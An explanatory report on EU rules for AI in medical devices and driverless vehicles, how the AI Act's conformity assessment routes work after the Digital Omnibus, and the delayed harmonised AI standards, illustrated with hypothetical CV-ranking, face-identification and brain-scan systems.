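The EU has one regulation for medical devices and another for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. Both sort products by risk. For all but the lowest-risk products, the manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. There have often been too few notified bodies. A device that contains AI and needs such a certificate is generally also a high-risk system under the AI Act. From August 2028, its manufacturer will have to show in a single assessment that it meets the requirements of both the AI Act and the relevant device regulation.

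Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, considered a deep-learning system that inspects Class III medical devices in a factory. Class III is the highest-risk class and includes stents, pacemakers and heart valves. In their example, a camera photographs each stent and a neural network passes or rejects it. They assumed that the AI Act treats such a system as high-risk because a missed defect could harm a patient, but neither device law nor the AI standards mention automated inspection. They also assumed that the model is locked, so nobody retrains it once it is in use.

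Device makers already have a way to validate pass/fail inspections. A common formula, the success-run theorem, gives the number of test items *n* that the system must judge correctly without a single miss:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

*R* is the reliability the maker wants to demonstrate and *C* is the required confidence. For high-risk inspections, typical values are 99% for *R* and 95% for *C*. The formula then gives 298.1, so the system must get 299 items right in a row. A system that caught 99% of defects would do this about one time in twenty.

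The AI Act sets no number that would conflict with this. The hard part is choosing the 299 items. With traditional vision software, an engineer can read the rule, such as a brightness threshold, and test a few borderline samples. Nobody can read a neural network's rule this way, so the test images have to cover the defects, product variants and lighting that the system will meet in production. Defects in medical devices are rare and hard to fake, so a manufacturer may struggle to collect enough.

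Zanon Diaz and colleagues found larger differences elsewhere:

- **Risk management.** The device standard covers product safety. The main AI standard they examined covers risks to a whole organisation, so the two use different terms and have different scopes.
- **Stored data.** Manufacturers may keep validation records for 70 years or more, but device law doesn't make them keep the raw training images. Emerging AI standards imply that they should, which could be very expensive for a company with thousands of inspection points.
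- **Explanations.** One AI standard recommends tools that show which part of an image influenced a decision. There is no agreed way to validate these tools, so the researchers would rather keep full records of the data, labels and model versions.
- **Monitoring.** Under device law, a manufacturer generally need not revalidate a pass/fail inspection until something goes wrong. The AI Act requires regular monitoring even of a locked model, because a new lamp or supplier can change the images it receives.

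One proposal, a sensible test under either law, is to run a new system silently for two or three months while human inspectors continue to make the decisions, and then compare the results. The study that proposes this only compares documents, many of them drafts or standards that the EU had not yet harmonised, so it can't show what compliance will cost. It does suggest that the AI Act would add some checks that device makers don't carry out today, especially in monitoring.

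### From track tests to a safety case

In Europe and many other places, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model of car. An authority, or a laboratory working for it, tests an example of the model against fixed requirements, such as stopping within a set distance. If the car passes, the manufacturer may sell any number of cars that match it.

Testing works for brakes because performance in a few stops is a good guide to the next thousand. A driving system has to deal with cyclists, roadworks, low sun and drivers who ignore red lights, in too many combinations to test. A manufacturer could also tune the system to pass a published list of tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, therefore requires a documented safety argument from the manufacturer and an audit of how it manages safety, in addition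 to the tests.

Such an argument is usually called a safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, and contrasts it with a single performance score. The manufacturer of a shuttle bus might claim that the bus is no more dangerous to pedestrians than one with a human driver. The manufacturer would then have to show that the bus detects pedestrians in the rain, can stop in time, and stops safely if a sensor fails. Each of these claims needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them. For example, if all the rain tests took place in daylight, they don't show that the bus detects pedestrians in the rain at night.

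Under the 2022 EU rules, approval works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer states where and when the system may drive, including the roads, speeds and weather.
2. It analyses the hazards and chooses scenarios of three kinds: normal traffic, critical situations and failures of the system itself. It must show that risk will not rise compared with human driving, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety.
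3. The authority makes spot checks to see whether the argument is logical, whether the manufacturer has built what it describes, and whether its own testing covered enough.
4. The authority then picks functions to test on a track, observes the vehicle in real traffic and simulates faults in individual components. Computer simulation can help with dangerous or rare situations but cannot replace the required physical tests.
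5. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, which covers design, testing, suppliers and the handling of incidents. The authority audits the system, and the certificate lasts for at most three years.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events. It also remains responsible for their safety, even though the authority has accepted the remaining risk.

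The EU also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under its small-series scheme, according to the Norwegian site Europalov. Such a cap limits the damage if a safety case turns out to be wrong, while the vehicles on the road provide evidence for a later decision. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the Commission lifted the limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking. This was a reasonable first candidate because the cars move slowly in a known building.

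### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global regulation on fully automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

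The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle that one country approves under the 1958 agreement can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Under the 1998 agreement, a country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the rules, but it can decline if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). (NHTSA is the US road safety agency.)

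The 1958 version was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so adoption at the end of January 2027 looks likely.

Mutual recognition makes the quality of each review more important, because a vehicle approved on a weak safety case in one country will be on other countries' roads too. Two competent authorities can agree on a stopping distance much more easily than on whether a safety case is convincing. A working group was still drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to expect, and planned to submit it in September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).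 The forum also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Who has to prove safety, and who tests

| Product | What the maker must show before sale | Who checks before sale | Tests by the authority or assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical device, US | Equivalence to an older device, or safety and effectiveness | The FDA | Normally none; the FDA reviews the maker's data |
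| AI medical device, EU | Compliance with device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act | A notified body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices | Few; it mainly reviews documents and audits the maker |
| Driverless vehicle, EU | No unreasonable risk compared with human driving | A national approval authority | Track, road and fault tests of its own choosing |
| Driverless vehicle, US | Compliance with general vehicle standards, which the maker certifies itself | No federal authority | None required before sale |

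In both Europe and the United States, medical device makers carry the burden of proof, but regulators mostly review documents rather than test the product. European vehicle authorities do more testing themselves. They can test a bus on a track with a sensor removed, whereas the effects of a diagnostic tool may take months to appear in patients. Their tests still cover only a sample of the conditions a vehicle will meet, and most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer.

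In the United States, it is largely up to NHTSA to find defects in vehicles once they are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, told the agency that a safety case in this system could become a self-attestation that nobody reviews, and asked for independent assessment. It also said that the UN benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is not enough without objective criteria. Two manufacturers could both claim to meet it while imagining very different drivers. Crash reports also need to be accompanied by the number of miles driven, since ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million.

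### Whether sector law is enough for AI

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that device law already covers the risks of medical AI. For example, a company that sells software to help pathologists find cancer must show that the software works clinically and monitor it after sale. The trade association says a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without adding a single meaningful safety check for patients. The argument is strong where the harm is a wrong diagnosis, because device assessors know how to look for that. The inspection study gives some reason to doubt that a separate procedure would add nothing, at least in manufacturing, where device law doesn't require routine monitoring of a locked model.

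In legal terms, the dispute is about two lists of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include those on medical devices. For products covered by Section B, which includes vehicle type approval, the EU must instead take the requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026)). Parliament's negotiators then tried to move devices to Section B through the Digital Omnibus. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the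 gap. In May 2026 the Council, which preferred parallel duties, prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The industry asked again in October for a single route, and Parliament was due to vote on revising device law in December (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

A broader objection to relying on sector law is that it mainly addresses physical harm, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Software that ranks patients by urgency could be accurate on average and still rank patients from one ethnic group too low. A device assessor might catch this by asking for results by ethnic group, but might also accept good average accuracy as sufficient.

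Vehicles show what Section B can mean in practice. The 2022 EU regulation includes a sample list of traffic situations in which pedestrians cross the road, on or off a crossing, or walk beside the road. The list doesn't distinguish between pedestrians, so a manufacturer could test every situation on it and never find out that its vehicle is slower to recognise people in wheelchairs. The Commission could fix that by requiring results for different groups of people, without applying the whole AI Act.

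Other rights are harder to fit into product approval. A driverless taxi films everyone it passes, and an engineer who can judge its brakes may not know whether the footage is lawful. Data-protection law covers the footage, but the approval authority doesn't check compliance with that law. For medical AI, a single route through device law would be cheaper, and probably as safe for most patients, if the requirements on bias, monitoring and human oversight stay binding and the assessors know how to check them.

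## Choosing the assessment route under the EU AI Act

Providers have little freedom to choose who assesses a high-risk system. Article 43 of the AI Act sets the route, and most stand-alone systems have only one. A provider has to work out whether its system is high-risk, which of the Act's lists it falls under, and who must then assess it. The Digital Omnibus changed the rules for each step in July 2026.

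A fictional firm of 30 people makes a tool that ranks CVs. It plans to start selling the tool in January 2028, a month after the rules for stand-alone systems begin to apply. An employer uploads a job description and applicants' CVs, and the tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and lists them in order. A recruiter decides whom to interview, but when 400 people apply she usually reads only the top 40 CVs. The firm built the tool on another company's language model and adjusted it using recruiters' ratings of old applications.

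Two other products take different routes. One is a face-identification system that compares faces on a football stadium's cameras with photos of banned fans. The other is software that flags possible brain bleeds on hospital scans.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The European Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, starts with whether the software is an AI system and what purpose its provider states for it. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The CV-ranking tool counts as an AI system, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience probably doesn't, because it only applies a rule that somebody wrote.

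An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Recruitment comes under employment, so the CV-ranking tool is on the list. The stadium system comes under biometrics, the first area. A passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity does not come under biometrics, because Annex III excludes that kind of check.

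An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party assessment of the product. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats this category as deliberately narrow. The brain-bleed software meets both conditions because it is a medical device and its risk class requires assessment by a notified body.

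The definition of "safety component" is important here, and the European Parliament and Council thought the old one risked covering too much. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify.

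In a lift, AI that detects a person in the doorway and stops the doors is a safety component. AI that decides which car to send, so that people wait less, is not, unless a fault in it could move a car while its doors were open. The provider states the intended purpose, so it has some influence over whether the software counts as having a safety function. But it can't change whether a failure would endanger people by describing the software differently.

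The change leaves some cases uncertain. Zanon Diaz and colleagues assumed that a camera system for inspecting stents would be high-risk. Quality control is now excluded, but only where it is unrelated to safety, and a missed crack in a stent could harm a patient. It is also unclear whether a camera that never leaves the factory counts as a component of the stent.

The amendments also provide that a product's AI does not become high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessor for reasons unrelated to health or safety. An example would be a video doorbell that needed one only because its radio might interfere with other equipment.

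### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers AI that performs a narrow procedural task. *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* lists three more cases: improving work a human has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, and doing preparatory work for an assessment.

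The maker of the CV-ranking tool can't avoid the high-risk classification by claiming that the tool only prepares the recruiter's decision. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling. The ranking also has a large effect on the outcome, since the applicant in 41st place will probably never have her CV read. A tool that only converted CVs to a common format would have a much better case for avoiding the classification.

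The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but simplified it. A provider that wrongly exempts its system skips the whole conformity assessment, and nobody else has to check its reasoning before the system goes on sale.

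The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, according to the text of Article 6 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) did not appear until May. datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

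### Who has to assess

The table below shows the assessment routes under the main rules, as amended. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the original text of those rules. In the table, "standards" includes common specifications.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | If the AI standards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8, such as CV ranking | The provider | Still the provider |
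| Annex III, area 1 (biometrics), such as face identification | The provider or a notified body, if the provider applied the standards | A notified body |
| Annex I, Section A, where product law always requires an outsider, such as brain-bleed software | A notified body | Still a notified body |
| Annex I, Section A, where makers who follow standards may assess themselves, such as toys | The maker, if it applied the standards under both laws | A notified body, on the most likely reading |
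| Annex I, Section B, such as cars and now machinery | Whoever the product's own law names | Depends on that law |

A system can be on both lists. If the brain-bleed software also ranked emergency patients by urgency, it would fall under Annex III as well as device law. Under the Omnibus, such a system follows the procedure in device law.

### Internal control, step by step

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* is less than a page long. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical file to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match the file.

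Someone at the CV firm would first check that the company has working procedures, such as one for handling complaints from employers. She would then go through the file and decide whether the evidence supports the claims in it, for example that the tool ranks men and women equally well. She would also check that the engineers built the version the file describes. The firm does not have to show any of this to an outsider before it sells the tool.

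The firm can't choose a notified body instead, because Article 43 doesn't provide that route for recruitment tools. It may hire an auditor, and a cautious employer might ask it to, but the auditor's report would not be a certificate under the Act. The lack of standards doesn't change who must do the assessment.

### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a much longer procedure. For the stadium system it would go roughly as follows.

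1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its technical file and the documents on its quality management system. It must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives the provider a decision with reasons.
3. It examines the technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them, possibly through a remote connection.
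4. If the evidence is too thin, it may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. It may get access to the model and its parameters, but only if it has exhausted all other reasonable means and gives reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
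7. It audits the provider periodically and may test the system again during these audits.

The assessor can get access to the data much more easily than to the inside of the model, which makes sense for the stadium system. She could look through the test photos and discover that very few show dark-skinned women, and she could run her own photos through the system without seeing its parameters. The parameters would matter more if she needed to find out why the system failed, or whether it had a hidden weakness that ordinary tests would miss.

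Assessors may need more than the provider's data, because a provider can choose easy test cases. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper by the association of medical device notified bodies, expects that assessors will sometimes need independent data sets for additional tests. It also notes that assessors' access to manufacturers' data must comply with data-protection law. An assessor who wants to test face identification independently will need thousands of photos of faces and a lawful basis for using them.

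Who carries out the outside assessment can depend on the customer or the provider. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment if a company builds a face-identification system on its own general-purpose model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

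### Why missing standards send biometric systems to a notified body

A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied available common specifications. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

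In December 2026, the stadium system's provider would have to plan for assessment by a notified body because most of the standards are unfinished, even if the provider had an excellent internal test team. The rule is sensible because, without a standard, a provider that assessed itself would both set the pass mark and decide whether it had passed. The notified body has no agreed pass mark either, but it can reject one that the provider has set too low.

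It would also have to examine two features that the Act requires for remote identification, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The system's logs must record when someone used it, which database it searched, which images led to a match, and who checked the result. Two competent people must also confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, so a steward could not turn a fan away on the system's match alone. The law may waive the requirement for a second person for police and border authorities where it is considered disproportionate.

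### Products that already have their own law

The brain-bleed software goes through a single assessment under device law, and the Omnibus widened its AI part. The notified body must now examine the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, as well as the product, and carry out later audits. The body has the same access to data and models as in the stadium example.

Toys are more complicated. Suppose a ride-on toy car uses AI to brake before it hits something. Toy law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment of the car if it has followed the harmonised standards for toys. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the design. The amended Article 43(3) contains two rules for such products that are hard to reconcile at first sight.

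- The manufacturer may assess the product itself only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- The manufacturer does not have to choose a third-party assessment only because the product contains high-risk AI, if the product's own law does not require one.

If the AI standards are still incomplete in August 2028, the first rule would require a notified body to assess the toy car. The manufacturer could cite the second rule and argue that, because it has followed every toy standard, the AI is the only reason the car would need that assessment.

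The preamble to the Omnibus supports the first rule. The European Parliament and Council write there that such a manufacturer could continue to rely on harmonised standards to comply with both laws. The manufacturer can therefore still self-assess, but it needs standards for the AI as well as the toy. Under the second rule, nobody can then demand a notified body if the manufacturer has applied both sets of standards. If the second rule went further, the first would have no effect.

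Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, reached a compatible conclusion about an earlier version, which contained the first rule but not the second. All four work for the German Accreditation Body but wrote in their own names. They noticed that a literal reading of Article 6 would exempt the toy car from the high-risk rules altogether. A manufacturer that follows the toy standards needs no outside assessor, and on that reading the AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs one.

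Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because it would leave the first rule with nothing to apply to. They would classify the product as if its manufacturer had applied no standards. The toy car would then need a notified body, which would make its AI high-risk. The manufacturer could return to self-assessment only by applying standards for both laws. The same reasoning applies to some boats. The new wording supports their view, since it refers to manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI and who may still use the standards-based option. The Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

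### Machinery moves to Section B

The Omnibus moved machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to machines directly. Medical device manufacturers had wanted the same change for their products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed the deal, which observers had expected in late April 2026.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that match those in the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover the essential requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the ones written for the AI Act.

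The machinery regulation will determine who assesses a machine. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it requires third-party assessment for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A saw that stops its blade when it detects a hand, and keeps learning to recognise hands after sale, would need an outside assessor. A saw whose manufacturer froze the model before sale may not, although a mistake would cause the same injury. The Commission must add requirements for machines, but the Omnibus does not require it to extend the list of machines that need third-party assessment.

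Medical devices stayed in Section A, but their manufacturers may get a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it can limit for Section A products because the laws covering those products already give at least equal protection. The benefit to the brain-bleed software's maker will depend on how strictly the Commission compares the AI Act with medical device law.

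### What the accreditation experts criticise

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the assessment procedures in the Section A laws, and their main criticism is of how AI is classified as high-risk. Legislators mostly wrote these laws without AI in mind and required outside assessors based on the risks products posed without AI. A product that is fairly harmless without AI therefore needs no outside assessor, so its AI is not classified as high-risk, even if the AI is what makes the product dangerous.

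Jacobs and colleagues' clearest example is custom-made medical devices. Device law exempts most of these from third-party assessment, including some in the highest risk class. If a hospital ordered custom-made diagnostic software whose errors might kill a patient, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply to it, because device law requires no outside assessor. The researchers think the legislators probably didn't intend this and call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make.

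The legislators did address another criticism from Jacobs and colleagues. Under the original Act, a notified body could sometimes approve a product without examining how its maker managed quality. The Commission's 2025 proposal required that examination but dropped the guaranteed checks of the AI system itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would replace one gap with another. The final version requires both the examination and the checks.

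Jacobs and colleagues' criticism of internal control still stands. Annex VI requires only a single check of the quality management system, with no later audits. They argue that a one-time examination is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The CV firm must still monitor its tool after sale, but no assessor will check whether it does.

### The dispute over self-assessment

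The German experts' employer accredits outside assessors, so it has some interest in a larger role for them. But the experts' argument does not depend on that interest, and others have made the more basic objection that the firm deciding whether the CV-ranking tool is good enough also wants to sell it. Under Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for relying on a maker's declaration, self-assessment is acceptable here only if authorities can punish the seller or get the tool off the market, because a faulty hiring tool can do serious harm. Authorities can act only if they find out that something is wrong, and a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the tool ranked her unfairly.

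In the preamble to the original AI Act, the legislators defended self-assessment as a starting point. Product certifiers had experience with safety, but stand-alone AI poses different risks, so the legislators limited outside assessment at first. This is a reasonable argument about capacity. If every recruitment and credit-scoring tool needed a notified body in December 2027, providers might wait months for an assessor who knew little about hiring or lending. Outside assessors are also not necessarily independent. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who are under contract to the providers they check.

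The different treatment of biometrics is harder to defend. When standards are missing, the stadium system's provider can't assess its own product, but the CV firm still can. Identifying people in a crowd may be more intrusive than ranking their job applications. That could justify stricter rules for biometrics, but it doesn't explain why a missing standard should matter only for biometrics.

The Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Recruitment tools would be a good early candidate, because one tool can rank applicants for hundreds of employers and the applicants can't inspect it. But the Commission will have little evidence on how well internal control works until national authorities inspect self-assessed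 systems and publish their findings.

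## Choosing what to measure a product against while standards are missing

Once the CV firm knows that it will assess its own tool, it has to decide what to assess it against. The AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a tester can't check either requirement without a more detailed text that specifies what to look for or measure. A kettle maker would buy the harmonised standard. In early December 2026, the CV firm can do that only for its quality management. For the tool itself, it has to choose which texts to use and be ready to defend its choices.

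### The planned standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write the AI standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the committee has to cover. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, datasets, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are conformity assessment and the provider's quality management.

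The table matches the Act's requirements with the planned standards. Most of the pairings come from a map in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard. ("EN" marks a European standard, and "prEN" a draft of one.)

| Requirement | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft went out for comment in May 2026 |
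| Article 10, data | prEN 18284, supported by prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Article 11, technical file | EN 18286, for the basic duty to have a file | Cited in the Official Journal; the map lists no standard for the file's full contents |
| Article 12, logs | prEN 18229-1, supported by prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 under the 2025 plan | In development; the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 covers only logs |
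| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft in circulation by July 2026 |
| Article 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |

The drafts in circulation are CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) for Article 9, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* for Article 12, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) for cybersecurity.

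Several supporting documents will supply methods. The CV tool reads text, so its maker will probably want the planned standard on evaluating language systems. The bias standard will matter mainly because the dataset standard refers to it as a means of meeting the Act's rules on detecting and correcting bias. A provider who buys only one of the two may need the other. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a planned guide, is meant to explain how the standards relate to each other, but it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

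### How the work fell behind

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the AI Act, so the experts started from a bill that legislators were still changing. In 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final law.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. These basic questions were still open two months before the original deadline. The committee missed that deadline, in April 2025, and the extended one in August. According to CEN's record for the logging draft, the committee should have sent it out for comment by 12 February 2025, but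 did so more than fifteen months later.

Before the EU moved the law's deadlines, companies worried that they would have too little time to apply the coming standards. Kilian and colleagues found this concern in interviews with 23 organisations, along with a concern that small firms would struggle most to apply them in time.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. The boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still make final comments on each draft before it went to "enquiry", when national standards bodies and other interested parties can comment.

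Normally, the committee deals with those comments and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. Under the October decision, the vote can be skipped if the result of the enquiry is positive. The committee then leaves the comments for the next edition, which it is to begin preparing as soon as the first is published. The first edition could therefore contain faults that national experts have already pointed out. The one advantage for providers is that the enquiry draft should be closer than usual to the published text.

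The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but they will miss that target for at least the logging standard, which is planned for publication on 30 May 2027.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, moved ahead of the others but still went through an approval vote. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard's public record, shows that the vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard, took effect on 14 October.

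The Commission therefore took about three months to get from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears on schedule and the Commission works at the same speed, providers will have a cited text around the start of September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. The CV firm, which wants to start selling in January 2028, would have about four months to compare its logs with the final text and rebuild them if necessary.

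### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 requires the organisation that makes an AI system to have procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, monitoring and complaints, but it does not specify the results the system should achieve. Providers must look elsewhere for those, so for most of them the standard changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims when it announces that the standard "changes everything".

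In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the annex that matches the standard's clauses to the law claims to cover:

- all thirteen elements of a quality management system in Article 17(1), from a compliance strategy to a list of who is responsible for what
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), under which the provider must draw up a technical file before it sells the system
- Article 72, on monitoring the system after sale.

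The annex marks Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt their quality system to their size, as not covered. A firm of 30 people that wants to simplify a procedure therefore has to justify doing so from the law itself, although the draft's introduction mentions the provider's size.

Article 17 also requires the quality system to include a risk management system. The draft's annex covers this element only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9, which has no cited standard yet. The CV firm can therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have to show by other means that its risk management complies with Article 9.

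These details come from the draft, and the annex of the published edition may differ. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions. A provider should therefore read the final annex alongside the Implementing Decision before relying on any clause. It should also check from time to time that the reference is still in the Official Journal, because the presumption ends if the Commission withdraws the reference.

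A standard also may not be able to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 at all. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The draft standard likewise defines the Act's essential requirements as those in the part of the law that ends with Article 15. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 suggests that it sees no problem, and an authority is unlikely to challenge a quality system that follows a cited standard. But a court that reads the law narrowly could give the citation less effect than the annex states.

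Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 and the detailed rules on what the technical file must contain still have no cited standard, so the provider of the stadium face-identification system still needs a notified body.

### The substitutes and their legal weight

A provider can measure a product against almost any sensible text, but some texts offer a stronger defence than others if an authority challenges the product.

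| Yardstick | Legal weight under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |
| Common specification | The same presumption, but the Commission has not adopted any |
| Commission guidelines | Not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law |
| Draft standard, or a finished one that the Commission has not cited | No presumption; the provider can offer it as evidence |
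| ISO/IEC 42001 | No presumption; a certificate concerns the organisation |
| Assessment catalogue | No presumption; its value depends on the tests and evidence it asks for |

**Draft European standards** are usually the best starting point because they were written for the AI Act and the Commission has commented on them. They can also clarify the Act's requirements. For example, Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically so that people can trace how it worked, and the draft logging standard explains that the logs should let someone reconstruct whether the system was still the version that went on sale and was working within its intended purpose.

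It then links the logging requirements to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough to identify the harm and find its cause. For the CV tool, the firm would have to decide whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible. If it is, keeping logs for a few weeks isn't enough, because an applicant may not suspect discrimination until months after the rejection. The firm could hardly have worked out this rule from Article 12 alone.

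But drafts can change, and each carries a printed warning that it is "subject to change without notice" and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. In October 2025 the logging draft was also going to cover transparency and human oversight, but by May 2026 it no longer included them. A firm that had planned its human oversight around that draft would have had to look for another document to measure its product against.

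**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. Certification bodies already issue certificates against it, but these are not proof of compliance with Article 17. The Commission decided that the standard could not satisfy that article, having found fundamental differences between the two texts in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

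If the CV firm were managing risks to its own objectives, it might insure itself against a lawsuit from a rejected applicant. The AI Act is concerned with the risk to the applicant, whose application would still go unread.

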